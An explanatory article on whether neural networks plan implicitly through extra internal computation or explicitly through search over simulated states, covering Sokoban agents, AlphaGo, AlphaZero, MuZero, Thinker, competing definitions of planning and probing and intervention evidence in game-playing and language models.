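# Implicit and explicit planning: extra computation inside a neural network versus search over simulated states

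## Background: planning, neural networks and computation at test time

In artificial intelligence, planning means choosing an action by working out its consequences. Most programs that plan do so explicitly. They use a model of the world to generate future states, and a search procedure compares those states and picks the action that leads to the best one. The best-known example is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat one of the world's strongest Go players in 2016. Some researchers argue that a neural network can also plan implicitly, without a separate search program, by forming and evaluating possible future actions within its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output.

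Much of the evidence comes from Sokoban, a Japanese puzzle game of the early 1980s about a warehouse keeper. The player moves one square at a time, up, down, left or right. Walking into a box pushes it one square in the same direction, provided the square beyond it is free. The player cannot pull a box or push two at once, and solves the level by getting every box onto a target. Here is a small position, with `#` for a wall, `@` for the player, `$` for the box and `.` for the target:

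```
######
#    #
#  . #
#@$ ##
#  ###
######
```

The box has to move one square right and one square up, and the player starts on its left. Pushing right first is the obvious move, but it loses the level because the box ends up directly beneath the target with a wall to its right and another below it. To push it up, the player would have to stand inside the lower wall. The solution is to walk round underneath the box, push it up, walk back round to its left and push it right. This takes six moves, two of them pushes.

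A program that has the rules can find this by simulation. The player can reach all four sides of the box, so there are four possible first pushes. Pushing right or down leaves the box in a corner. Pushing left puts it against the left-hand wall, where it can slide up and down but never come away. Pushing up leaves the puzzle one push from solved. The program compares the four results and pushes up. *Solving Hard AI Planning Instances Using Curriculum-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a full-scale system of this kind, in which a neural network guides Monte Carlo tree search, a method that grows a tree of simulated futures. The system's basic actions are pushes, because a solution contains far fewer pushes than moves.

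The other way is to show a trained network the picture of the board and let it compute for longer before it moves. Its output might favour the push to the right after a short computation, but the walk round after a longer computation on the same picture. The system never produces a simulated board. If the network represented and compared possible future pushes during the extra computation, then it planned implicitly, though researchers disagree about how much a network must do to count as planning.

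### States, actions, policies and values

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. A state is everything about the present situation that affects what can happen next. In Sokoban, the state consists of the layout of walls and targets and the positions of the boxes and player. The actions are moving up, down, left or right. A world model, or transition model, predicts the next state from a state and an action. A programmer can write one for Sokoban in a few lines of code.

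A policy tells the agent how to act. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the standard definition: a policy π assigns to each state s a probability π(a|s) for every action a. The value of a state is the total future reward that the agent can expect if it starts there and follows the policy:

v(s) = E[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …]

R₁ is the next reward, R₂ is the one after it, and E is the average over any randomness. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less.

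Actions with the same immediate reward can lead to states with very different values, as the small position above shows. *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) gave its Sokoban agents 10 points for completing a level, 1 for getting a box onto a target, −1 for taking one off, and −0.01 for every step, with a limit of 120 steps. Without discounting, the six-move solution earns 10.94. An agent that pushes right at the start can only lose 0.01 per step until time runs out, and finishes on −1.20. The good first push and the bad one each earn −0.01 immediately, so they differ only in the value of the states they lead to.

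The value of a state equals the expected next reward plus the discounted value of the state that follows (the Bellman equation). With a complete model of the environment, one can solve the equations for all states exactly, but the computation needed to solve them directly grows with the cube of the number of states. A single Sokoban layout with 40 floor squares and four boxes has about 3.3 million arrangements of boxes and player, and every new level has a different layout. Iterative methods need less computation, but they still have to work through the states.

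An agent with perfectly accurate values would need to look only one step ahead, and an agent with a perfect policy would not need to look ahead at all. This is why training can stand in for search. In what is called amortisation, the designer uses a great deal of computation during training so that a quick network output can replace a search each time the agent acts. That output may rely on heuristics, which are rules that map features of the present state to an action without considering what follows. The heuristic "never push a box into a corner that is not a target" is enough to rule out the obvious push above, so avoiding that trap does not show that an agent plans.

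### What a network computes, and what stays fixed

A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers, called activations, into another. To get the activation of one unit, or neuron, the network multiplies each activation in the previous layer by a weight, adds the products and a constant called a bias, and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. As *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch* (2026) describes, the activations in any layer are therefore functions of those in the layer before, and so on back to the input.

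A single neuron can detect a corner in Sokoban. Suppose its first input is 1 if there is a wall to the right of a square, its second input is 1 if there is a wall below the square, and each is 0 otherwise. Both weights are 1, the bias is −1.5, and the non-linear function replaces negative numbers with zero. The activation is then 0.5 if both walls are present and 0 if either is missing. A later layer could use this activation to lower the probability of pushing a box into the corner, without simulating any future states.

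A forward pass runs an input through the network's layers once to produce an output. For a Sokoban agent, the input is the board, and the output is usually a policy, which gives a probability for each move, along with an estimate of the value. During training, an algorithm evaluates the outputs against some measure of success and adjusts the weights, a term that usually includes the biases. The weights usually stay fixed after training, but the network computes new activations for each input.

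In a feedforward network information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, so a forward pass performs a set number of operations. A recurrent network feeds some of its activations back in as input. If h stands for these carried-over activations, x for the picture of the board and f for the network's layers, then the computation runs

h₁ = f(h₀, x), h₂ = f(h₁, x), h₃ = f(h₂, x)

and can continue as long as the designer allows. The function f and its weights are the same on every line, and so is x. Only h changes. Guez and colleagues used networks of this sort, which repeat their layers several times within each step of the game; one such repetition is a tick. A version with one layer module and nine ticks has exactly as many weights as a version with one module and one tick, and it does roughly nine times the work in that module.

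A "fixed network" here is one whose weights do not change, though the number of computing steps it runs may vary. Experimenters can increase that number by adding thinking steps, during which the agent keeps computing on the same observation and takes no effective action. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that runs three ticks of computation per step, so adding five thinking steps at the start of a level gave it fifteen additional ticks before its first move.

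Thinking steps are one form of test-time computation, which is any computation used on a problem after training, with the weights unchanged. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) includes repeated sampling, longer deliberation, search over partial solutions and checking answers. It notes that this computation improves only the answer to the current query, whereas better training improves the answers to all queries. Explicit search and extra ticks both count as test-time computation, so an improvement with more time does not show which kind of planning a system does, or whether it plans at all.

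### Models during training and models at decision time

An agent can use a world model at two different times. In decision-time planning, the agent consults the model when it has to act, starting from its current state. In background planning, the agent uses the model beforehand to improve its policy, for instance by training on simulated experience, and may then act without consulting the model. In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues cite model-predictive control, which optimises a sequence of actions from the current state, as a classic example of decision-time planning, and Dyna, which trains a policy on data from a simulated environment, as a classic example of background planning.

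Many systems do both. MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns its own model and runs a tree search over it, uses the search both to choose moves and to produce the targets from which its policy learns. Hamrick and colleagues separated these uses by building versions of MuZero that used search for only some of them, and tested these versions on eight tasks, including Sokoban and 9-by-9 Go. Planning helped most during learning, by supplying better targets and data, and helped less when the trained agent acted. A network can therefore gain its skill from search during training but do no search when it plays, so knowing how it was trained is not enough to tell what it computes when it chooses a move.

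Model-free training is reinforcement learning that adjusts a policy from reward without giving it a separate world model. The term describes what the designers supply, and the network's weights may still come to encode part of a model during training. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined a Sokoban network trained this way and found that it had learned weights encoding the change of position each action produces, which is part of a transition model.

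### Why Sokoban is a test of planning, and how good a test

Many pushes in Sokoban cannot be undone, unlike a wrong turn in an ordinary maze, because the agent can push boxes but not pull them. A single push can make a level unsolvable long before the failure becomes apparent, so trial and error within a level is a poor strategy. Solving Sokoban in general is also PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that can be solved with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the puzzle.

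Researchers mostly use small boards of 8 by 8 or 10 by 10 squares, with four boxes and four targets. They generate thousands of levels so that an agent cannot succeed by memorising solutions. *Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) used a new level for every episode and reported that its model-free baseline agents solved fewer than 60% of levels after a billion training steps. At the time, this looked like good evidence that the game requires internal simulation.

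It looks weaker now because, two years later, Guez and colleagues trained plain feedforward networks, without a model of the environment, that solved more than 90% of unseen levels of ordinary difficulty. Those networks may have planned a little within their layers, or a large stock of heuristics may be enough to solve most boards of this size. A high score is consistent with both explanations, so later work studied harder levels, extra computation time and the networks' activations.

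### Three claims that need separate evidence

Arguments about implicit planning often conflate three claims: that a network represents the future, that it computes over that representation, and that more computation at test time improves its choice.

A network represents the future if its activations carry information about later states or actions. Researchers usually test for this with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a chosen piece of information from the activations. Bush and colleagues used probes to predict, for each square of the board, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. If an agent behaves regularly, its future moves can be partly predicted from the current board, so a probe might predict them even if the network does not represent them. Bush and colleagues therefore trained comparison probes on the raw board, and these did far worse.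 Even so, a network's activations can contain information that has no effect on its output.

A stronger claim is that the network computes over its representation of the future, meaning that it uses the represented future to make its choice, for example by extending a possible route, finding it blocked and replacing it. Changes in the probe's readings from tick to tick give some support for this claim. Experimenters can get stronger evidence by changing selected activations and measuring how the behaviour changes. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports a representation that predicts the agent's actions about 50 steps ahead and has a causal effect on them. Such an effect does not show that the network compares alternatives, because a single stored route could steer the agent just as well.

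Gains from additional computation are the easiest of the three to measure and to overinterpret. Guez and colleagues found that their recurrent agent solved more of the harder levels when they made it wait before moving. A planner would be expected to improve in this way, but the network's structure might also explain the gain. Its layers are convolutional, meaning that they apply the same small set of weights at every square, and a layer that looks at a 3-by-3 patch carries information only one square further each time it runs. More repetitions might therefore help by giving distant parts of the board time to affect one another. Guez and colleagues added a shortcut that spreads information across the whole board at once, which makes this explanation less likely for their agent but doesn't rule it out.

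A network could also plan without benefiting from extra computation at test time. A feedforward network that runs its layers once cannot spend more time on a position, but it could still represent future moves and use them to compute its output. Researchers have looked for this in networks that play chess.

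## How explicit search over simulated states works

A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position and a game lasts about 80 moves, so there are roughly 35⁸⁰, or 10¹²³, possible sequences. In Go the figures are about 250 and 150, which gives roughly 10³⁶⁰. No program can simulate them all. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how AlphaGo kept its search small. It stopped partway through a game and estimated who would win from there, which limited the depth, and it limited the breadth by concentrating on moves to which a policy network gave a high probability. Both the estimated winner and the move probabilities can be wrong for a particular position, so AlphaGo used them as starting points for Monte Carlo tree search, which updates its estimate of each move as simulations accumulate.

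### Monte Carlo tree search, step by step

The search builds a tree of positions. The current position is the root, and each branch is a move to another position. The program runs hundreds or thousands of simulations, each of which normally adds a position to the tree. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, which uses the simplest form of this procedure to play chess, shogi and Go.

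A simulation begins with selection. Starting at the root, the program keeps taking the move with the highest score until it steps outside the tree it has built so far. The score of move a in position s is

Q(s,a) + c·P(s,a)·√N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

Q(s,a) is the average value that earlier simulations found after move a, from the viewpoint of the player whose turn it is in s. P(s,a) is the prior, the probability that the network gave the move before any search. N(s) is the number of visits to position s, and N(s,a) is the number of times the search has taken move a from there. The constant c sets the weight of the second term, which is large for moves with a high prior and few visits. Each visit to a move shrinks that term, so Q matters more as the search goes on.

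In the next step, called expansion, the program applies the rules of the game to the selected move and adds the resulting position to the tree, with a branch for each legal reply.

The network evaluates the new position in a single pass. It outputs a probability for each reply, which becomes that reply's prior, and a value between −1 (a loss) and +1 (a win). The original AlphaGo had separate policy and value networks. It averaged the value network's estimate with the result of a rollout, in which a much cruder but faster policy played the game to the end from that position.

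In the last stage, backup, the program retraces the path to the root, adding one to each move's visit count and including the new value in the move's average. In a two-player game, the value changes sign from one level to the next because a good result for one player is bad for the other.

When the simulations run out, the program plays the move from the root with the most visits, because a move collects many visits only if its value stays high over repeated simulations. Choosing the move with the highest Q would be riskier, since a single mistaken evaluation may have given a high average to a move tried only once.

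### A worked example

Suppose a position has two moves, A and B. The network gives A a prior of 0.8 and B a prior of 0.2, but B is better because every simulation through A returns −0.2 and every simulation through B returns +0.6. With c = 1.5, c·P is 1.2 for A and 0.3 for B. Q is 0 for a move with no visits, and N(s) starts at 1 because the network evaluates the current position before the first simulation.

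| Simulation | Score of A | Score of B | Move taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 + 1.2 × √1 / 1 = 1.20 | 0 + 0.3 × √1 / 1 = 0.30 | A |
| 2 | −0.2 + 1.2 × √2 / 2 = 0.65 | 0 + 0.3 × √2 / 1 = 0.42 | A |
| 3 | −0.2 + 1.2 × √3 / 3 = 0.49 | 0 + 0.3 × √3 / 1 = 0.52 | B |
| 4 | −0.2 + 1.2 × √4 / 3 = 0.60 | 0.6 + 0.3 × √4 / 2 = 0.90 | B |
| 5 | −0.2 + 1.2 × √5 / 3 = 0.69 | 0.6 + 0.3 × √5 / 3 = 0.82 | B |

The first two simulations go to A because of its prior. A's poor value and two visits then lower its score below B's, so the third simulation goes to B. A program that stopped here would still play A, which has two visits to B's one. After five simulations, B has three visits and A has two. If the values stay the same, B has about 760 visits and A about 40 after 800 simulations, the number AlphaZero used for each move in training.

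The search has corrected the prior, but only because the values were more accurate than the prior. If the network had been wrong about B's value, the same arithmetic would have led to the worse move. The prior also affects how soon the correction comes. If B's prior were 0.02 and A's 0.98, the search would not try B until the twentieth simulation. This delay may explain why AlphaGo played better with priors from the weaker of two policy networks. The weaker network imitated human experts. The stronger one had been improved further by reinforcement learning and beat the weaker one in more than 80% of games. Silver and colleagues suggest that human players consider a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one.

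A search can also train the network that guides it. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any human games by playing against itself, using 1,600 simulations per move. Training adjusted the network's move probabilities towards the search's visit counts, and its value estimate towards the game's result. In the example above, this would push the prior for A from 0.8 towards 0.05. The next search starts from the better prior and so produces better targets. This is amortisation, and the chess network of Leela, an open-source program, learned from search results in much the same way.

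### MuZero: searching over learned states

AlphaZero relies on the rules of the game throughout its search, to work out the next position, to list the legal moves and to recognise the end of the game. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced these uses of the rules with a learned model made up of three functions:

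s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ)

rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)

pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ)

The function h turns the observations so far, such as recent board positions or screen images, into a list of numbers s⁰, called a hidden or latent state. The function g takes a latent state and a hypothetical action aᵏ and predicts the immediate reward rᵏ and the next latent state sᵏ. The function f predicts a policy pᵏ and a value vᵏ from any latent state. The tree search works as it does in AlphaZero, except that its nodes hold latent states instead of board positions.

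During training, the algorithm runs the model five steps ahead along sequences of real play and adjusts all three functions so that the predicted rewards, policies and values match their targets. A latent state need not contain enough information to reconstruct the board. MuZero checks which moves are legal only at the root. Deeper in the tree, the search could in principle follow an illegal move or continue after the game has ended. It relies on the network to learn to give illegal moves very low probabilities and to keep the value constant once a game is over. MuZero still matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 textbook, counts among its main lessons that a model can be useful for planning without predicting what the agent will see.

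MuZero's planning is explicit, even though a person cannot read these latent states directly. A program outside the network applies the selection rule to choose which transition to simulate next, stores each simulated state as a separate node, averages the values and counts the visits. The network only predicts what follows from a given state and action, and how good the result is. An observer could log every sequence of actions that MuZero considered without knowing anything about the network's activations. In an implicit planner, the network itself would have to carry out the steps that the program handles here, whether it learned to do so or its designers gave it the structure of a search algorithm.

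### Thinker: learning what to simulate

MuZero chooses which actions to simulate using a hand-written formula. In *Thinker* (Chung, Anokhin and Krueger, 2023), the agent learns how to choose them as well. Before each real move, it takes 19 imaginary steps in a learned model. At each step, it chooses an action to simulate and decides whether to continue from the predicted state or return to the real one. The system forces a return after five steps in a row, because the model's predictions may be poor further out. Imaginary steps earn no reward, so the agent learns to simulate useful sequences only because they lead to better real moves.

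The agent does not have to remember everything it has simulated, because a program summarises the tree in a list of fewer than 100 numbers, including the average return, the best return and the visit count for each action. An agent with memory learned well without these hints, but an agent with neither failed to learn to plan. The learned strategy differed from Monte Carlo tree search. In Sokoban, for instance, the agent tended to return to the real state once a simulated push had made the position irreversible.

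Thinker is closer to implicit planning than MuZero is, since a network selects what to simulate and evaluates the results. But the simulated states still come from a separate model, and a person can view them as pictures of the board. *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) classes both systems as explicit planners. The distinction is even less clear in Agima, a more recent system described in *Train An Imaginative Agent* (2026), where a single model proposes actions, generates images of their results and evaluates them before acting. A person can still inspect those images, unlike a plan that exists only in a network's activations.

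### How much search adds

In Go, Silver and colleagues found that search raised AlphaGo Zero's Elo rating from 3,055, when the network played its most probable move, to 5,185, when it searched for five seconds per move. A 200-point Elo advantage means winning about 75% of games. In Sokoban, Chung and colleagues found that their agent solved 94.5% of levels after 50 million frames of training, against 56.7% for the same learning algorithm without the model. The recurrent network of Guez and colleagues, which has no separate model, had reached about 93% after the same number of frames, so the gap Chung and colleagues found does not show that Sokoban needs explicit search.

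Unlike these comparisons, Hamrick and colleagues separated the effect of search during training from its effect when the trained agent acts. They did this by restricting MuZero's use of search on Sokoban, 9-by-9 Go, a small maze game called Minipacman, the Atari games Ms. Pacman and Hero, and three problems of controlling a simulated body. They scaled the scores so that an untrained network gets 0% and the full MuZero gets 100%.

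| Where the agent used tree search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (training targets came from looking one step ahead) | 46.7% |
| Only to choose actions during training | 66.7% |
| Only to compute training targets | 68.5% |
| For both purposes during training, but not afterwards | 90.3% |
| For both purposes during training, and when the trained agent acted | 100% |

An agent trained with search thus kept about 90% of its full score when it acted without search. That figure is a median, and the effect varied widely between tasks. Search at decision time was crucial in Go and in Acrobot, a control problem, but made little difference in Sokoban.

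More search did not reliably help either. Hamrick and colleagues let trained agents use up to 625 simulations per action on the tasks other than Go, although most had trained with 50 or fewer. At 625, the median score was 4.7 percentage points below the standard agent's. Errors in the learned model may have contributed, but replacing it with an exact simulator raised scores by a median of only about 2 points over the standard agent.

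A further test, which replaced Monte Carlo tree search with breadth-first search, helps to explain why. Breadth-first search tries every action regardless of its prior. With five simulations in Sokoban, it tries each of the agent's five actions once and picks the one that leads to the highest value. The agent did substantially worse this way than when it simply followed its policy, even with the exact simulator. Hamrick and colleagues infer that the value estimates were unreliable after actions the policy rarely took, because the network had seen little of what followed them. A search that ignores the policy can therefore lead the agent towards states where the errors are largest.

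### Trading training for search

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured the rate at which training can replace search at decision time in Hex, a game in which two players compete to connect opposite sides of a board. He trained about 200 networks of different sizes with the AlphaZero method, on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9, and saved copies at many points in training. He then had copies from the 9-by-9 board play with search trees of 1 to 512 nodes. Training always used 64-node search, as *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) notes in a reanalysis of the data, so the differences in play between tree sizes came entirely from search at test time.

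For every tenfold increase in training computation, an agent could use about one-fifteenth as much computation at test time and play equally well. For a network of a given size, for example, a tree of 450 nodes could shrink to roughly 30 after ten times as much training, and to roughly 2 after a hundred times as much. The trade-off ends at a tree of one node, where the agent relies on the network's output alone. Jones had expected computation to improve play much less at test time than in training. He attributes the near parity to the narrower task of a search, which has to improve the choice in only one position.

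The result comes from a small game, in which the method reached almost perfect play after about three hours of training on one graphics card. Nor does it show that a system can do without search altogether, because the extra training was itself full of search. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022), which studied AlphaZero on Connect Four and Pentago, makes this plain in its formula for the computation that self-play uses:

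C = S·T·F·D

S is the number of training updates, T the number of simulations per move, F the compute needed for one forward pass, and D the number of new positions per update. The exchange does not show whether the better-trained network relies on heuristics or looks ahead within its layers.

### Costs and benefits

The most basic requirement of explicit search is an adequate model. AlphaZero had the exact rules. MuZero had to learn its model, but in Go it matched a search that used the real rules, even when Schrittwieser and colleagues gave the trained program up to 10 seconds per move, about a hundred times longer than its searches in training. In Atari games the benefit of more search levelled off at around 100 simulations, presumably because the learned model was less accurate there. Thinker and the original MuZero use deterministic models, which predict one outcome for each action and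 may therefore work poorly in environments with random outcomes.

Small errors in a model compound, because each prediction starts from the one before. If a model gets each step right 98% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets five steps in a row right 90% of the time but twenty steps only 67%. A deeper search covers later consequences but depends on less reliable predictions.

Branching limits depth as well. With only four possible moves at each step, Sokoban has about a trillion sequences of 20 moves, though many lead to the same positions. A good policy network helps by ruling most of them out. In chess, AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second while Stockfish, the champion conventional program of 2016, examined 70 million, yet AlphaZero did not lose a game in their 100-game match. Silver and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero also benefits from averaging its evaluations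 over many positions, because the errors tend to cancel. Stockfish instead assumes that each side will play the move that looks best for it, so one badly overrated position can determine the result of the whole search.

A search with 800 simulations also needs about 800 forward passes per move, while a policy alone needs one. Thinker takes 20 steps of computation for every step in the game, in addition to the computation needed to train its model.

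Explicit search lets the user increase or decrease the amount of computation without retraining. AlphaZero's play kept improving with more thinking time, and it gained more from the extra time than Stockfish did, but in MuZero's results such gains depended on the task.

Explicit search also leaves a record that people can inspect. For one position from an informal game against Fan Hui, then the European Go champion, Silver and colleagues showed the prior and value of each candidate move, the share of simulations it received, and the continuation AlphaGo predicted. Fan Hui answered with a different move, and said afterwards that he preferred the one AlphaGo had predicted. An observer can similarly check Thinker's imagined boards before the agent moves. MuZero's record is harder to use, because it gives the actions and values but no readable positions. *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement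 Learning Agents* proposes that, because explicit plans can be inspected, they should be a better guide to what an agent will do than the activations of an implicit planner, where an observer would first have to establish that there is a plan.

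## What would count as planning inside a network

Whether a network's activations contain a plan depends partly on the definition of planning. Researchers have used at least three, which give different answers even in some simple cases.

### Three definitions

The oldest of these definitions comes from Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning. Its chapter *Planning and Learning with Tabular Methods* counts a computation as planning if it uses a model of the environment to produce or improve a policy. The chapter's planning methods simulate experience with the model, compute values from the results, and use those values to improve the policy.

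Guez and colleagues read definitions of this kind as requiring explicit deliberation, in which an agent considers possible futures before it acts. The chapter's wording is broader because it also covers background planning. It does not require the model to be a separate module, so a model encoded in a network's weights could qualify.

Guez and colleagues prefer to define planning by what an agent can do. They argue that if a network has learned to imitate a planner almost perfectly in a difficult domain, and its choices show the same foresight, it seems arbitrary to deny that it plans. They therefore look for three properties in an agent's behaviour. The agent should generalise to new situations, because a planner can work out what to do in a position it has never seen. It should learn from little data, because the rules of a game are easier to learn than the value of every position. And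 it should do better when it has more time to compute.

Bush and colleagues return to the agent's internal workings. They define a plan as a sequence of possible future actions, and they say an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets the plans influence its actions. The agent can predict the consequences by any method, so it does not need a separate model.

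The definition has to be adapted for language models, because their actions are the words they write. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) say a model is planning if its internal representation of a later word causes it both to write that word and to choose earlier words that fit it. For example, a model completing "Someone who handles financial records is" must choose between "a" and "an" before it reaches the noun. If a representation of "accountant" makes it write "an" and then "accountant", the model has planned. A model that has just read "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", but this doesn't count as planning, because the model would write "is" next whatever the answer. *What's the plan?* (2026) uses two similar conditions.

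### The sceptic's case

A network that chooses the same moves as a planner may simply have learned many heuristics. In chess, a knight that attacks two valuable pieces at once usually wins one of them. A network could recognise the geometry of this "fork" and favour the move without representing the capture that follows. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) cite evidence that networks of the kind used in chess tend to add together the results of many shallow computations, as one would expect from a large collection of heuristics. Such a collection could also generalise well, since a rule about forks or corners applies to boards the network has never seen.

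Another explanation is amortisation. A network trained on the results of searches learns to match the planner's answers, but the training doesn't require it to repeat the planner's steps, so it may reach the same answers by recognising patterns.

Finding information about future outputs in a network's activations is not enough to show that the network plans. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe on its activations could probably predict many of its future outputs, but counting in twos takes no planning. Probes can also detect information that a network never uses.

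The sceptic's last complaint is that "planning" loses its meaning if it covers any repeated computation that improves an answer. To find the square root of 2, one can start with a guess of 1 and repeatedly average the guess with 2 divided by the guess. This gives 1.5, then 1.4167, then 1.4142. Each step improves the answer, but nobody would call this planning.

The same can happen when an agent chooses actions. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (Hanna and Corrado, 2025) describes an agent on a row of ten squares with a reward at the right-hand end. An internal switch initially determines whether the agent walks left or right. Flipping the switch earns no reward and doesn't move the agent, but an agent that starts out set to walk left soon learns to flip it before walking. It spends a step "thinking" and then acts better, although it has not predicted or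 compared anything. With more training, it learns to walk right in either setting and stops flipping the switch. Hanna and Corrado prove that, in their model, an optimal policy never spends a step on thinking.

### Four test cases

The table applies the three definitions to four systems.

| System | Uses a model to improve a policy | Behaves like a planner | Forms, evaluates and follows plans |
|---|---|---|---|
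| Lookup table of perfect moves | Perhaps when someone compiled it, but not in use | Plays perfectly, but gains nothing from extra time | No |
| Network distilled from search | In training; during play only if it uses a learned model | Largely, if it copies the planner well | Depends on its internal workings |
| Route-finder that spreads activation across a grid | Yes | Yes | Debatable |
| Language model that reasons in text | Yes, if predictions in the text improve its choice | Yes, if longer reasoning helps | Only if its choice depends on the written plan |

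A table could list the best move for every Sokoban position. Under the textbook definition, compiling that table from the rules is planning, but looking up a move is not. This gives an odd result for Dyna-Q, the chapter's own example of a planning agent, because it also picks its actions from a table, which it fills in partly from simulated experience. In a small maze, an agent that made 50 simulated updates per real step needed about three episodes to find a near-optimal route, while one that made none needed about 25. An observer who saw only the finished tables could not tell which agent had planned. A defender of the definition can reply that planning is a process, so one has to ask when an agent planned as well as whether it did.

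The behavioural definition has more difficulty excluding the table, which gives the best move on every board. Extra time doesn't improve the table's play, but it wouldn't improve a perfect planner's either, so this test can't distinguish them. Guez and colleagues address this by testing agents in domains too large to memorise. An 8-by-8 board with one player, four boxes, four targets and any arrangement of walls has roughly 10³⁰ possible positions, too many to store a move for each. This rules out memorisation, but an agent could still rely on heuristics, which take far less space.

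The chess network that Jenner and colleagues studied is a real example of a distilled network, because it learned from tree searches that an earlier model had run. If such a network copies its teacher well, the behavioural definition should count it as a planner. But it runs its layers only once per position, so unlike its teacher it cannot use extra thinking time, which is one of the definition's three properties. One could reply that these properties are signs of planning, and an agent need not show all of them.

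Bush and colleagues' definition can classify one network as planning and another as not planning, even if both choose the same move in every position anyone has tried. One might rely on heuristics while the other forms and evaluates plans. This distinction matters for predicting what the networks will do in unfamiliar positions and for changing their behaviour by altering their activations, because the two networks could respond differently in either case.

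**The route-finder.** Suppose every open square of a maze holds a number. The goal starts at 0. On each tick, every other square takes the smallest number among its neighbours and adds 1. In a corridor with the player at the left and the goal at the right, the numbers spread like this:

```
start    ?  ?  ?  ?  0
tick 1   ?  ?  ?  1  0
tick 2   ?  ?  2  1  0
tick 3   ?  3  2  1  0
tick 4   4  3  2  1  0
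```

The player then walks towards smaller numbers. This method is a simple form of dynamic programming, which *Planning and Learning with Tabular Methods* treats as planning. The links between neighbouring squares are the model, because they encode which moves are possible. The route-finder also meets the behavioural definition, since it works in any maze and extra ticks help until the numbers reach the player.

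It is less clear that the route-finder forms and evaluates plans. Each number is a predicted consequence (how many steps remain), but the system never generates a particular route and then evaluates it. A sceptic might add that water poured into a maze finds the exit in a similar way. The best reply is that water has no action to choose, whereas the numbers reflect the effects of possible actions and then determine which one the player takes.

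Sokoban is harder for a system of this kind. In a maze, the player's square is the whole state, so one number per square covers every state. A single Sokoban layout can have millions of states, too many for each to have its own number on the grid. A network that spreads activation across a Sokoban board therefore has to leave something out, such as where the other boxes will be at the time of a given push.

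A language model can write out possible moves and replies before it answers. This falls between explicit and implicit planning, because no separate program runs the search, but the plan is in the text and not only in the activations. It is hard to tell whether the written plan determines the model's choice.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, studied planning in four-in-a-row, a two-player game on a 4-by-9 board. They turned 9,696 written reasoning traces from 14 models into search trees and tried to predict each chosen move from its tree. A shallow formula scored only the positions immediately after each candidate move, while a full-tree formula also used everything deeper. The shallow formula predicted better for every model they fitted. On turns where the two formulas disagreed, only the shallow formula was right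 1,236 times, and only the full-tree formula was right 512 times. When they deleted selected paragraphs of reasoning, the choice of move again depended mainly on the shallow parts.

More reasoning nevertheless helped GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, which won more games at high effort than at medium effort. The models therefore gained from extra thinking time, as the behavioural definition requires, but mostly did not act on the deeper plans they wrote. They may still have planned one move ahead, since models that considered more candidate moves tended to win more often.

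### What each kind of evidence can show

If an agent with fixed weights chooses better after extra ticks of computation, its computation was unfinished when it would normally have acted. This rules out a lookup table, which has nothing left to compute, but the extra ticks may still help for reasons other than planning, such as giving information time to spread across a board or letting the agent switch from a bad habit to a good one.

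Researchers can also test behaviour without adding computation. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) gives a model a graph with a start and a target and trains it to answer without writing intermediate steps. It counts the model as capable of latent planning at a given depth if the model beats random guessing by a statistically significant margin, however small. A heuristic that is right slightly more often than chance would also pass.

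A probe shows that activations carry information about the future if it clearly beats comparison probes trained on the raw input or on a network with random weights. Researchers must then test whether the network uses that information. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested language models on rhyming couplets and found that probes could read the coming rhyme from activations at the line break. When they replaced those activations with ones from a couplet with a different rhyme, only one model, Gemma-3-27B, often switched to the new rhyme. The others took the rhyme from the last word of the first line, so the information at the line break had almost no effect and may have been a by-product of attention to that word.

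Interventions like this one can show that a network uses a representation, but not that it holds more than a single stored route. The altered activations may also carry information about the present, because a square where a piece will later land may already matter for another reason. A large enough change can also break the network. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) count a feature as part of a plan only if suppressing it changes the next word, changes at least one later word, and removes the planned word. If the output becomes nonsense, or if the planned word was already in the prompt, they record the result as "can't say".

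Negative results are ambiguous too. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) found no plan for the rhyme at the line break in the open models it tested. The models may choose the rhyme only when they reach it, they may be too small to plan, or they may plan in a form that the feature-finding tool cannot detect.

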